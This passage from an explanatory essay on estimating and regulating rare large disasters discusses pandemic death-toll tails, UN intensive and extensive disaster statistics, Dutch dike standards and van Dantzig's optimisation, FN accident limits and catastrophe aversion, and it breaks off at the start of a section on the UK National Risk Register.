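The average yearly death toll depends heavily on how quickly the probability falls as pandemics get larger. Suppose pandemics that kill more than 7 million people have a yearly probability of 1.6%, and that above this size, the probability of exceeding a given death toll is inversely proportional to that toll raised to a fixed power. With a power of 2, such pandemics kill 224,000 people a year on average. With a power of 4/3, the one in Fan and colleagues' curve, they kill 448,000. With a power of 1.1, they kill about 1.2 million. The yearly chance of exceeding 7 million is the same in all three cases, and the powers would be hard to distinguish using a few centuries of data. With a power of 1 or less, the average is infinite.

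Such an average cannot be right for pandemics, because no pandemic can kill more people than are alive. With a power of 1.1, about 45% of the 1.2 million comes from deaths beyond the first eight billion in a single pandemic. A model has to cap the tail at the size of the population, which makes the average finite. But the average then depends heavily on the probability the modeller assigns to pandemics that kill a tenth or half of humanity, and there are no historical data on influenza pandemics of that size.

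Fan and colleagues' estimate has a milder form of this problem. Their most extreme check against AIR's model is at 30 deaths per 10,000 Americans, and about half of the area they use for severe pandemics lies beyond that point. Much of the estimated loss therefore comes from extending a formula past the last available check.

As with the river town's flood records, past averages for pandemics are more likely to be too low than too high. If Madhav and colleagues are right, pandemics that kill more than 100 million people account for about 45% of expected deaths but have only a 0.6% chance of occurring in any given year, so a 100-year record has about a 55% chance of containing none.

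Real outbreaks have followed this pattern. When Madhav and colleagues fitted a curve to the sizes of dangerous outbreaks from animal viruses, both the average and the tail grew as they extended the data from 1995 to 2010 and then to 2020. They suspect both that the longer record captured more extreme events and that outbreaks really became more severe. The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed about a hundred times as many people as earlier Ebola outbreaks, so an estimate based on the record in 2013 would have been badly wrong.

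According to Madhav and colleagues, the main textbooks on infectious disease do not cover how to estimate such risks. Work on the subject has come from companies and interdisciplinary teams, including Cirillo and Taleb (2020) and Marani and colleagues (2021).

Simulation adds information that a death record lacks. Researchers have measured how quickly influenza spreads, how far people travel and how long vaccines take to make, and they can use these measurements to simulate pandemics larger than any on record. This improves on extending a curve, because critics can question each input separately. But the size of the largest simulated pandemics still depends on the extreme values the modellers allow for transmissibility and fatality, and there is little historical evidence about those extremes.

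An approximate average may be enough for many decisions. Fan and colleagues compare their estimate of 720,000 pandemic deaths a year with the 1.1 million deaths from HIV/AIDS and 300,000 maternal deaths in 2015. Even the bottom of their range, 430,000, is above the number of maternal deaths, and none of the estimates approaches the 8.8 million deaths from cancer. Pandemics therefore belong among the major causes of death, but whether they rank above or below HIV/AIDS depends on the model used.

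### Expected losses and preparedness spending

Madhav and colleagues observe that the 2.5 million expected deaths from respiratory pandemics are close to the roughly 2.4 million that ordinary lower respiratory infections cause every year. The two are a real example of hazards A and B. They argue that large epidemics deserve at least as much planning as endemic diseases, because a sudden spike in deaths may disrupt an economy more than a steady toll. A count of deaths leaves out this economic damage, which is a reason to give pandemics additional weight.

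Fan and colleagues conclude that the benefits of further investment in preparedness are likely to be well above its cost. This is plausible because, with an expected loss of $490 billion a year, an additional $10 billion of yearly spending would pay for itself if it reduced the loss by about 2%. If the 2.5 million deaths in the newer estimate were valued at the same average of about $680,000 each, the loss would be $1.7 trillion and the required reduction only 0.6%. Neither study shows that $10 billion would achieve either reduction.

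The newer model offers only limited help in judging what such spending would achieve. Madhav and colleagues write in their 2023 paper that the timing of control measures is one of the strongest influences on the size of an outbreak, but their table of test results shows almost no correlation between timing and the number of infections. The initial rate of spread and the strength of the measures have much larger correlations. A finance ministry deciding whether to pay for faster detection or stronger control measures would get conflicting advice.

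Madhav and colleagues suggest a possible standard of protection: every country would be ready for a respiratory epidemic with a yearly probability of 5%, which in their model kills about 5.6 million people worldwide. But pandemics with return periods of 35 years or less account for only 13% of expected deaths. If countries met the standard but gained no protection against anything larger, at least 87% of expected deaths would remain. In practice, the same laboratories and monitoring systems would also help in larger pandemics, and could stop some of them while they were still small. Most of the potential value of preparedness spending comes from reducing deaths in these larger pandemics, so a test against a 1-in-20-year event could miss most of the benefit.

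Paying for such protection over many years is politically difficult. Even if the estimate of 2.5 million deaths a year is correct, there is about a 52% chance that no respiratory pandemic killing a million people will begin in any given decade. Madhav and colleagues describe a cycle in which governments spend heavily during a crisis and lose interest soon after it ends. After the relatively mild 2009 influenza pandemic, some analysts concluded that the world had prepared too much. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a G20 panel co-chaired by Lawrence Summers called for a large increase in funding, and its proposal led to the international Pandemic Fund.

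## Small frequent disasters and large rare ones in United Nations risk reports

Public health statistics leave out pandemics that have not happened yet. International disaster statistics, by contrast, covered major earthquakes and cyclones but left out most of the local floods, landslides and fires that damage homes every year. Since 2009 the United Nations disaster-reduction office (UNDRR, formerly UNISDR) has published reports that try to count both large and small disasters. In the countries these reports cover, a few large disasters cause most of the deaths, while thousands of small ones cause nearly half of the economic loss.

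### Where the dividing line came from

UNDRR's *Extensive disaster risk* (2017) defines the term as the risk of low-severity, high-frequency events, most of them highly localised. UNDRR's *Intensive disaster risk* (2017) covers high-severity disasters of medium to low frequency, such as strong earthquakes and tsunamis.

The distinction between intensive and extensive risk began as a way to clean up data. Analysts preparing the 2009 report had more than 126,000 local loss reports from 12 countries. Most national databases went back only 30 or 40 years, and a few entries from extreme events with much longer return periods hid any trend in the others. *Preliminary Extensive Risk Analysis for the Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk* (Serje, 2010) describes how the analysts found the smallest set of reports that contained the most deaths and destroyed houses, labelled those reports intensive,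 and studied the rest as extensive.

For the 2011 report, two groups of researchers refined the method and set a fixed rule. A loss report is intensive if it records at least 30 deaths or at least 600 destroyed houses, and otherwise it is extensive. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) keeps this rule but acknowledges that any numerical threshold is arbitrary and that return periods would work equally well.

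The rule classifies each municipality's report separately, and one disaster can produce many reports. EM-DAT, the main public database of disasters worldwide, has a single entry for Hurricane Mitch in Honduras in 1998. The national databases, most of which use a system called DesInventar, split the same hurricane into many local reports, and most Honduran municipalities reported no deaths. A storm that killed 25 people in each of four towns would count as four extensive losses, although 100 people died. Serje found an average of about two reports per event, so the effect on most disasters is small. But disasters that cover the largest areas are the most likely to be split, which makes the extensive share somewhat too high.

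### Deaths and damage

Serje's analysis covers 21 datasets from Latin America, Asia and Africa.

| Recorded loss | Extensive | Intensive | Extensive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss reports | 141,810 | 1,237 | 99% |
| Deaths | 43,932 | 332,109 | 12% |
| Houses destroyed | 812,222 | 3,850,132 | 17% |
| Houses damaged | 5,140,819 | 3,952,482 | 57% |

Intensive disasters rank first by deaths and destroyed houses, and extensive ones by damaged houses. (Serje's text gives extensive disasters 51% of all housing damage, but the table implies 43% for destroyed and damaged houses combined.)

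Later reports covered more countries and estimated economic losses. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2013*, using data from 56 countries and two Indian states, attributes 13% of deaths and at least 42% of economic losses to extensive disasters. The 2015 report, which covers 82 countries and three states, attributes 14% of deaths and more than 45% of economic losses to them. In the 65 countries and two states with consistent records since 1990, extensive disasters also caused most of the injuries, displacement and physical damage.

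The ranking therefore reverses for injuries, displacement and physical damage, but not quite for financial losses, which are nearly equal for the two kinds of disaster. People trying to save lives could use the same database as people trying to keep families in their homes and still prioritize different disasters.

Extensive disasters account for a low share of deaths partly by definition, because the rule classifies the reports with the most deaths as intensive. But under the same rule, the share varies widely between countries. In the United States, according to Serje, extensive disasters caused 88% of disaster deaths between 1960 and 2009. In Iran, 71 intensive reports account for 72,737 deaths and 2,323 extensive reports for only 2,543. Jordan and Syria had no intensive reports.

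Chile's figures reverse the usual pattern. In the 20 years ending in 2009, extensive disasters accounted for 88% of disaster deaths but only 21% of destroyed houses. A major earthquake struck Chile in 2010, so the ranking by deaths may partly depend on when the record ends.

The combined totals are just as sensitive to single events. Adding Indonesia and Mozambique to the sample nearly doubled the intensive losses because of two disasters, the 2004 tsunami and the drought of 1982–1985. The extensive share also depends on the type of hazard. PreventionWeb describes an analysis of 30 countries with high flood mortality in which extensive floods caused about 70% of flood deaths from 1976 to 2016. Those floods killed an average of 40 people each, so the analysis must have used a cut-off higher than 30 deaths, which would also raise the extensive share.

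### Why small disasters were missing

EM-DAT includes a disaster only if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100 or leads to a call for international assistance. A landslide that kills three people and damages eight houses may meet none of these conditions. Reinsurers also publish global totals, but these totals start from insured losses, and most households in poor areas have no insurance. The DesInventar database sets no minimum size for the disasters it records.

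UNISDR's *The Globalised Landscape of Disaster Risk*, part of the 2013 report, combined the two kinds of record for 40 low- and middle-income countries. Direct losses from 1981 to 2011 came to about $305 billion, of which international databases had recorded only 67%. Two years later, UNISDR extrapolated from 82 countries to the whole world and estimated direct losses of about $250 billion for 2012, compared with $157 billion in EM-DAT.

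These estimates mix two methods. For large disasters, the analysts used EM-DAT's figures, which include expensive infrastructure. For small ones, they used a model to price counts of damaged houses, local infrastructure and crops. Small disasters' share of economic loss depends on those modelled prices, so it is less certain than their share of deaths.

UNISDR also says that small disasters are neglected because they rarely threaten important economic or political interests. Fires, for example, have caused 13% of housing damage in the Indian states of Odisha and Tamil Nadu since 1990, and their number is rising in informal settlements and villages. The problem can look solved because building codes and fire services have largely ended great city fires like those that destroyed much of London in 1666 and Chicago in 1871.

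Better records can make disasters appear to increase. UNISDR found that deaths from extensive disasters had risen almost fourfold since 1990 in countries with consistent data. Its analysts checked for reporting bias and found only a few countries where improved reporting could explain the upward trend. The countries with low reporting bias held more than 95% of the population covered and supplied 74% of the reports. UNISDR judged the effect of better reporting to be low to moderate.

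Serje had also checked for reporting bias in the long-established databases of the Andean countries. Reports per person there rose much more slowly than total reports, which Serje took as evidence against a large bias. The argument is weak, because dividing by population corrects for population growth but not for better reporting. In the same databases, deaths per person from extensive disasters fell slightly. The whole sample shows a steep rise, so newer databases may be responsible for part of it.

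### Direct losses and wider costs

The figures so far cover only direct losses, such as damage to buildings, infrastructure and crops. *Resilience Pays*, UNDRR's 2025 global assessment report, puts these at $180–200 billion a year from 2001 to 2020, up from $70–80 billion a year from 1970 to 2000. Governments reported losses of at least $1.1 trillion to the UN for 2015–2023, or about $120 billion a year, though many have trouble measuring their losses.

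UNDRR also estimates that disasters cost more than $2.3 trillion a year once cascading and ecosystem effects are included. These effects cover losses to health, education, livelihoods, ecosystems and supply chains, according to UNDRR's online summary. The summary gives $2.3 trillion as the total in one place and as the indirect costs alone in another, but the difference is less than a tenth of the figure. A bigger concern is that indirect costs make up over 90% of the estimate either way, and nobody can confirm them from an inventory of damaged property.

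Including these costs could make either kind of disaster rank higher. Repeated floods can close the same schools and use up the same families' savings year after year, while one catastrophe can push a small country into a debt crisis. A single worldwide total does not show which effect is larger.

### Dividing the loss into layers

Disaster policy uses a similar division to decide how to pay for losses. Under *risk layering*, a government prevents the frequent losses, insures the middle layer or pools it with other countries, and relies on reserves, loans or outside aid for the extreme layer.

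Suppose a country has a 50% chance each year of a flood that costs $20 million, a 4% chance of a cyclone that costs $200 million and a 0.5% chance of an earthquake that costs $2 billion. To keep the sums simple, assume at most one happens in any year. The expected annual loss is $28 million. Dividing the exceedance curve by size of loss gives three layers.

| Layer of the year's loss | Yearly chance of reaching it | Expected annual loss in the layer | Usual policy |
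|---|---|---|---|
| First $20 million | 54.5% | $10.9 million | Prevent |
| $20 million to $200 million | 4.5% | $8.1 million | Insure or pool |
| Above $200 million | 0.5% | $9.0 million | Reserves, loans or aid |

The earthquake's losses span all three layers, with the first $20 million in the bottom layer and the last $1.8 billion in the top one.

If better drainage costing $3 million a year halved the chance of the flood, it would save $5 million a year on average. Insuring the bottom layer would be a poor alternative. An insurer charging 50% more than its expected payout would want about $16 million a year, and the floods would still happen. Since the country has a loss of this size roughly every other year, most of the premium would come back as payouts, and the insurer would keep the rest.

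Prevention also suits this layer because governments can control many of its causes. UNISDR lists badly planned cities, damaged wetlands and forests, poverty that forces people onto dangerous land, and weak local government. All of Panama's municipal areas report extensive losses, although the country lies south of the hurricane belt and has few earthquakes.

Insurance for the middle layer would cost about $12 million a year at the same 50% margin, $4 million more than the expected payout. In return, the government would never have to find that $180 million in a single year. Setting aside the average loss of $28 million a year would not give the same protection, because the country would need 71 years without a disaster to save enough for the earthquake.

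The value of this protection depends on the size of the economy. UNISDR reports that Canada and the United States would have difficulty absorbing a loss only if it were as rare as a 1-in-500-year event. Countries including Bolivia, Mozambique and Pakistan would struggle with losses expected once every 3 to 25 years. Even after using every available source of finance, Mauritius would run short of money with a 1-in-62-year loss and Madagascar with a 1-in-24-year loss.

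The top layer accounts for about a third of the expected loss in the example, and it has the least dependable funding. Insurers charge more, relative to the average payout, to cover rare, large losses. The usual alternative is foreign aid, but over 20 years the gap between what UN humanitarian appeals requested and what they received grew by more than 800%.

Layering is a poor guide to preventing deaths. A government that confined prevention to frequent losses would not address the causes of 86% of the deaths in the 2015 data. Even in purely financial terms, the rule has exceptions. In UNISDR's simulations for Honduras, where severe disasters are fairly common, larger investments aimed specifically at large-scale events also made economic sense.

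### Ten-year averages in the Sendai targets

The Sendai Framework, the UN agreement on disaster risk for 2015–2030, has seven targets. Four concern losses: deaths, people affected, direct economic losses and damage to critical infrastructure. The other three concern national strategies, international cooperation and early warning.

UNDRR reports that average yearly deaths and missing persons from disasters fell from 1.61 per 100,000 people in 2005–2014 to 0.79 in 2014–2023. It credits early warning, preparedness and better planning. Ten-year averages smooth out ordinary variation, but a single catastrophe can still change them substantially.

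The average toll in 2015–2023 was 41,683 deaths a year, which implies that the rate covers about 5.3 billion people. One disaster that killed 200,000 of them would add about 0.38 to the ten-year average, raising the rate from 0.79 to 1.17. That would reverse nearly half of the improvement, and a second such disaster would reverse almost all of it. The starting date matters as much. The Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 200,000 people on 26 December 2004, six days before the baseline decade began. If it had struck a week later, the reported improvement could have been about 50% larger, even though no one was better prepared.

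Years with few deaths are also common even when the underlying risk has not changed. Swiss Re's *Natural catastrophes and man-made disasters in 2015* (2016) counts about 26,000 people dead or missing in 2015, twice as many as in 2014 but far below the average of 66,000 a year since 1990. Better warnings have probably saved many lives, but the halved death rate is weak evidence of how many they saved.

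The number of people affected each year also rose between the same two periods, from 1,158 to 2,028 per 100,000. UNDRR attributes this partly to better reporting and partly to more people living in exposed places. The number of countries using the UN's monitoring platform grew from 88 when it opened in 2018 to 163 by October 2024.

Publishing the death rate with and without intensive disasters would make the target more informative and use the distinction for its original purpose again. Extensive disasters are common enough that a sustained fall in their death rate would suggest better protection, provided that reporting stays consistent. Estimating any change in risk from the rare disasters that cause most deaths would require a model of possible events, as it does for pandemics.

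## Dutch flood defences and limits on accidents with many deaths

Since the 1950s, Dutch engineers have used a model of possible floods to set protection levels. *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016), by the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, explains the reasoning behind Dutch dike policy. It reports that a storm surge broke through the dikes of the southwestern Netherlands on 1 February 1953 and killed 1,836 people. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), the mathematician David van Dantzig estimated the economic loss at 1.5–2 billion guilders and calculated how high the new dikes should be.

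Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built each dike to withstand the highest flood recorded there. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder plotted 50 years of high tides at Hook of Holland and found that the yearly chance of exceeding a given level fell by the same proportion with each extra centimetre. Under this pattern the chance never reaches zero, however high the level, so no dike is completely safe.

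The government's Delta Commission calculated that the water could have risen to 5 metres above the standard sea level in 1953 if every contributing factor had peaked at once, compared with the 3.85 metres it reached, according to PBL, a Dutch government research institute. Based on tide records, the yearly chance of a 5-metre level was about 1 in 10,000. That probability became the standard for North and South Holland, while standards in other areas were as lenient as 1 in 250, according to *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, a textbook chapter.

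Fifty years of tide records are too few to confirm the water level that would be exceeded once in 10,000 years. Van Dantzig conceded that nobody could know whether the line fitted to the records still applied to such rare floods, and the highest floods tended to lie above it. When his colleagues refitted the line using only storms that had followed a particular path, the extra height needed to halve the probability of a flood exceeding it rose from 21 to 25 centimetres. For a level two metres higher, that change makes the estimated probability almost three times as large.

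### Van Dantzig's optimal dike

Van Dantzig looked for the dike height that minimises the cost of building plus the expected cost of the floods that still occur. In its simplest form the calculation uses six quantities:

- h, the height added to the dike, in metres
- k, the cost of each added metre
- p0, the yearly flood probability before the work
- α, the rate at which that probability falls with each metre
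- V, the loss if the area floods
- δ, the yearly discount rate, written as a decimal

Raising the dike by h metres reduces the yearly flood probability to p0·exp(−αh). Multiplying by V gives the expected annual loss. A fund that earns interest at rate δ can pay for this loss indefinitely if it starts with the annual loss divided by δ. The total to minimise is therefore:

kh + p0·exp(−αh)·V/δ

Each added metre costs k. It also reduces the second term, at a rate of α times that term's current size. The total is lowest where the two balance:

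k = α·p0·exp(−αh)·V/δ

Since p0·exp(−αh) is the flood probability after the work, rearranging gives the optimal probability:

p* = kδ/(αV)

The matching height is h = (1/α)·ln(p0/p*). Any fixed cost of starting work affects whether to build at all, but not how high.

For the central part of Holland, van Dantzig's cautious values were k = 42 million guilders, p0 = 0.0038, α = 2.6 and V = 10 billion guilders. He took δ as 2%, the interest rate minus the growth rate of the economy, because the property behind the dike would keep growing in value. The optimal flood probability is then 42 million × 0.02 / (2.6 × 10 billion), or about 1 in 31,000 a year. Reaching it requires adding 1.83 metres to a dike that could hold back 4.25 metres, for a total of about 6.1 metres.

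The work would cost about 77 million guilders, apart from fixed costs. It would reduce the expected annual loss from 38 million guilders to 323,000, and the fund needed to cover future floods from 1.9 billion to 16 million. A fuller calculation, which allowed for sinking land and doubled V, gave 6.73 metres. Van Dantzig thought this combined too many pessimistic assumptions and that about 6 metres was safe enough.

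The optimal probability depends on the value at risk, the cost of protection and the steepness of the tail, α, but not on the current danger, p0. An engineer who thought the existing dike ten times safer would raise it by about 0.9 metres less, but would aim for the same final probability. This makes the method more useful for rare hazards than a simple ranking by expected loss, although an error in α affects both the target and the height.

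Deaths were harder to include. Van Dantzig suggested multiplying V by a factor to cover both lost lives and the disorder that follows a flood. Doubling V halves the optimal probability of flooding but adds only 27 centimetres to the dike, because the height depends on the logarithm of V. He estimated that doubling the losses of 1953 would imply about 100,000 guilders per death, which he considered far too high as a general rule, but his own figures imply about 1 million. At 50,000 guilders per death, the dike would be about 2 centimetres higher, an increase he thought technically impossible and emotionally unacceptable. He concluded that the authorities had to choose the factor, because scientists could not calculate it.

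In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" for a growing economy, because it returns to the same flood probability after each round of work even though the possible damage keeps rising. If property values grow by 2% a year, they double in about 35 years, and if the flood probability stays constant, the expected annual loss doubles too. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam argues that under some conditions the government should instead keep the expected loss within a constant range. The flood probability must then fall as the area behind the dike becomes richer.

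### The standards since 2017

Nearly 10 million people live in the parts of the Netherlands that could flood, according to the Unie van Waterschappen, the association of regional water authorities. The old standards specified a water level that each dike had to withstand. Since 1 January 2017 the law has instead set a maximum probability of flooding. That probability also depends on the dike's strength, because a tall dike with a weak foundation can fail at a water level well below its top.

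Three considerations determine how strict each standard is. The first is that nobody behind the dikes should face a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. The second is how the cost of stronger dikes compares with the damage they would prevent. The third is the number of possible casualties. The Delta Programme's *What are the consequences of the new policy relating to flood risk* explains that standards are stricter where a flood could cause many casualties.

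An invented example shows why one rule is not enough. A rural area has 2,000 residents and €100 million of property, while a city has 500,000 residents and €50 billion of property. In both places, half the residents would leave before a flood and 1% of those who stayed would die. A resident's yearly chance of dying is then 1/200 of the yearly flood probability, so the individual limit allows floods no more often than once in 500 years in either place. Suppose raising the dike by one metre costs €40 million in each place, with α and δ as before. Van Dantzig's formula then gives a yearly flood probability of about 1 in 325 for the rural area and 1 in 160,000 for the city.

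The individual limit determines the rural standard, and cost–benefit analysis determines the city's. Without the individual limit, people in poor or thinly populated areas would get less protection because a flood there would cause smaller losses. But that limit alone would allow a flood that killed 2,500 people in the city once every 500 years.

The actual standards range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,000,000 a year, according to Dutch Water Sector. Economic analysis supported higher protection along the Rhine and Meuse, but not the general tenfold tightening that a second Delta Committee had recommended in 2008. Many existing coastal standards already seemed relatively high.

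The Netherlands has 237 flood-defence segments. Each has a lower limit and a stricter "signal value", which allows the authorities to start strengthening work in time, as the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Deltaprogramma* (2023) describes. Authorities must assess the defences at least every 12 years. They finished the first round under the new standards at the end of 2022, and the national assessment, *Landelijk veiligheidsbeeld primaire keringen* (2023), found that 38% of segments met the legal standard.

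That result is less alarming than it sounds, because a segment can fail its standard and still be very unlikely to flood soon. A segment with a flood probability of 1 in 5,000, for example, fails a standard of 1 in 10,000. Usually only part of a failing segment needs strengthening. The remaining work is still large, and Waterschap Hunze en Aa's' *Beoordeling van de keringen* (2023), a water authority's guide to the assessments, projects that the national programme will strengthen about 1,500 kilometres of flood defences over thirty years.

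Dutch policy also includes land-use planning and evacuation to limit the damage when a dike fails. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2023) found that authorities rarely used these measures and nearly always chose to reinforce the dike. Evacuation reduces deaths when a dike fails and, unlike reinforcement, does not encourage more building on the floodplain.

### Limits on frequency and deaths

Industrial safety regulators often assess the risk of large accidents with an FN curve, an exceedance curve that shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. They draw a limit on the same graph and consider an installation too dangerous if its curve rises above that line.

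The limit usually takes the form F = C/N^s, where C sets the height of the line and s its slope. *Flood risk evaluation*, another chapter of the textbook, reports that the Dutch criterion for industrial installations has C = 0.001 and s = 2. The maximum allowed frequency is therefore a hundred times lower for accidents with ten times as many deaths.

British practice uses a slope of 1, so the maximum tolerable frequency falls to one tenth when the number of deaths is ten times higher. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A line of slope 1 through that point has C = 0.01.

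| Deaths in one accident | Dutch limit per year | British limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The Dutch line is 100 times stricter at 10 deaths and 10,000 times stricter at 1,000. The difference at 10 deaths comes from where the regulators placed their lines, and the further hundredfold difference at 1,000 comes from the Dutch line's steeper slope. A line with a slope of 1 allows as many expected deaths from accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people as from accidents that kill 10 to 100. With a slope of 2, the larger accidents are allowed only a tenth as many expected deaths as the smaller ones.

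The numbers have different legal meanings in Britain and the Netherlands. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005), a comparison of British and Dutch regulation, says that even identical criteria can have different effects because the legal systems differ. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* also notes that British criteria for new development near existing plants concern the risk to an individual. The table is therefore a better guide to the two countries' attitudes to large accidents than to the safety of their factories.

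Dutch governments do not apply the industrial limit to floods. A dike failure could kill more than 1,000 people, yet even the strictest dike standard, 1 in 1,000,000, is a thousand times looser than the industrial limit for that many deaths. Cost probably explains much of the gap. A government can refuse a permit for a dangerous factory, but it has to pay for stronger dikes to protect people who already live behind them.

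FN limits can also give perverse results. Suppose one design for a chemical plant has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people, and another has a 2-in-1-billion chance of one that kills 1,000. The first just meets the Dutch limit and the second breaks it, although the second causes only one fiftieth as many expected deaths. This happens because a plant fails if its curve crosses the limit line at any point, however far below the line it is elsewhere. In their research review *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) object that such limits have little theoretical basis.

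### Is one large accident worse than many small ones?

A slope of 2 makes sense only if 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions with the same expected number of deaths. This preference can conflict with fairness, as Ralph Keeney argued in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980).

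Consider two people and two policies. Under the first, one person will certainly die and the other is safe. Under the second, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but the second policy shares the risk equally. It also creates a 25% chance that both die. Let u(n) be the value a decision maker places on an outcome with n deaths. Preferring the fairer policy means:

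¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1)

This simplifies to ½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1). Someone with this preference prefers an even chance of zero or two deaths to one certain death, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion. Anyone who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths therefore cannot hold both preferences.

The conflict is smaller in practice than in the example. If two areas each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of flooding each year, both will flood in the same year about once in a million years. Making their risks equal adds only that much chance of a double disaster. A storm that hits both areas matters far more, but Keeney's proof assumes independent risks. It also assumes a fixed number of expected deaths. The Dutch government pays to reduce that number, so its standards can give everyone a minimum level of safety and large cities extra protection.

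Whether people want to avoid simultaneous deaths depends on what other harm those deaths would cause. Rheinberger and Treich note that the US president and vice president do not travel together, because losing both would leave the government without its leaders. They contrast this with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft has a fatal defect, but nobody knows which. If they fly separately, one will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die and a 75% chance that nobody does. Schelling thought the family should fly together, even though the expected number of deaths is the same either way.

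Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argue in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that no formula based only on the number of deaths can measure an accident's effect on society, because accidents are also signals of future trouble. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it changed how Americans regulated nuclear power.

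An invented case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 100 plants of a new design will each run for 30 years, and experts put the chance of an accident that kills 50 people at 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. That implies 15 expected deaths. A small accident then kills 3 people and reveals a flaw that raises the estimated chance to 1 in 1,000, which implies 150 expected deaths. The estimate has risen by 135 deaths, far more than the 3 the accident caused, even though the calculation counts every death equally. A bus crash that kills 30 people might reveal almost nothing new. The signal argument therefore supports investigating surprising accidents thoroughly, whatever their size, but gives little support to a limit based on N squared.

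Public opinion provides even less support. The textbook chapter on flood risk says regulators chose the steeper slope because the public is averse to accidents with many deaths. But of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 point towards catastrophe acceptance, 3 towards aversion and 3 are mixed. Of 222 respondents to a survey about the London Underground, only 20% thought 25–30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

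The exceptions are hard to interpret. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked people to choose between one certain death in a group and an equal, independent risk for every member. When the group had 100 members, 100 of the 118 respondents chose the certain death, but when other researchers later repeated the question, 42 of 53 chose the shared risk. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants preferred the certain option when the question described lives saved, but 78% preferred the gamble when it described the same outcomes as deaths.

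These surveys are weak evidence about what governments ought to do. The choices were hypothetical, and most concerned fewer than 1,000 deaths. Some respondents may also have failed to grasp large numbers, so that 1,000 deaths felt less than ten times as bad as 100, which would explain their answers but not justify them. The surveys do undermine the claim that regulators must use a steep limit because the public demands it.

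The case for counting every death equally is simpler. A person who dies alone in a car loses as much as a person who dies in an explosion with 999 others. Standard cost–benefit analysis follows this principle by multiplying expected deaths by a fixed value per death. Departing from it can lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can eliminate only one of two risks, a 1-in-100 yearly chance of 10 deaths or a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths. The first causes 0.1 expected deaths a year and the second 0.01. A regulator who weights accidents by the square of their deaths would eliminate the second and save a tenth as many lives on average.

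The best reply is that some losses grow faster than the number of deaths. Van Dantzig expected the cost of a flood to rise sharply once the flooded area was too large for the rest of the country to house the survivors and reclaim the land. Beyond some point, he wrote, national existence would become impossible. Rheinberger and Treich describe a similar argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares a certain loss of 200 people with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million, about two thirds of the US population. Expected deaths are the same, but Sunstein would give priority to the second risk because losing most of a country is much worse than a million separate losses of 200 people.

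This reply is convincing for disasters on that scale, but analysts can accept it without giving some deaths more weight than others. They can count each death once and then add the harm from lost institutions, failed recovery and later deaths. An industrial accident that kills 1,000 people would rarely threaten a country's ability to recover. The argument is therefore weakest between 10 and 1,000 deaths, where the Dutch limit is much steeper than the British one, and strongest for disasters far larger than any single factory could cause.

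## How the United Kingdom separates acute risks from chronic ones

The Dutch and British accident limits apply to one kind of hazard at a time. The UK government also compares very different kinds of hazards, including pandemics, power cuts, droughts and terrorist attacks. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment.

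The UK's National Risk Register covers *acute risks*, which the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as discrete events that need a sudden emergency response. A separate publication covers *chronic risks*, long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. Officials score acute risks for likelihood and impact but give chronic ones no comparable scores, so the two lists cannot show whether a slow social harm deserves more attention than a possible catastrophe.

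### How officials score an emergency

For each risk, officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. They score its impact on human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations, then combine the results into one score from 1 to 5. A second score from 1 to 5 gives the likelihood. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) includes these examples of the scales:

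| Score | Deaths | Economic cost | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | 9–40 | Tens of millions | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | 1–5% |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | Billions | 5–25% |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions | Over 25% |

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in five years. For malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, the period is two years, because those threats change faster. The different periods make the scores harder to compare. An event with a 2% yearly chance has about a 9.6% chance over five years and a 4% chance over two, so an accident would score 4 and an equally likely attack would score 3.

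The 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The linked scenarios are probably variants of the same risk, such as river and coastal flooding, rather than emergencies that happen together, because the matrix has exactly eight extra entries for such variants. According to an earlier description of the official method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the method scored only single events, not several emergencies at once.

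### The pandemic entry and the ends of the scale

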